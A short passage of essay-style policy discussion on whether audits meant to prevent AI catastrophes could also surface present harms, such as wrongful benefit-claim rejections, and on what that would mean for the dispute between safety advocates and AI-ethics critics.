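Which harms should take priority is partly a moral question that observations can't settle, but they can show how often anyone has to choose between them. An independent auditor with access to a company's records could look for both signs of sabotage and a program that wrongly rejects benefit claims. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so researchers might not resist such audits much.

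AI-ethics critics would have less reason to call audits designed to prevent catastrophes a distraction if those audits also uncovered many present harms. If the audits mainly helped large companies keep out smaller rivals while complaints about existing products went unanswered, safety advocates should conclude that the critics were right about who benefits from warnings of catastrophe.
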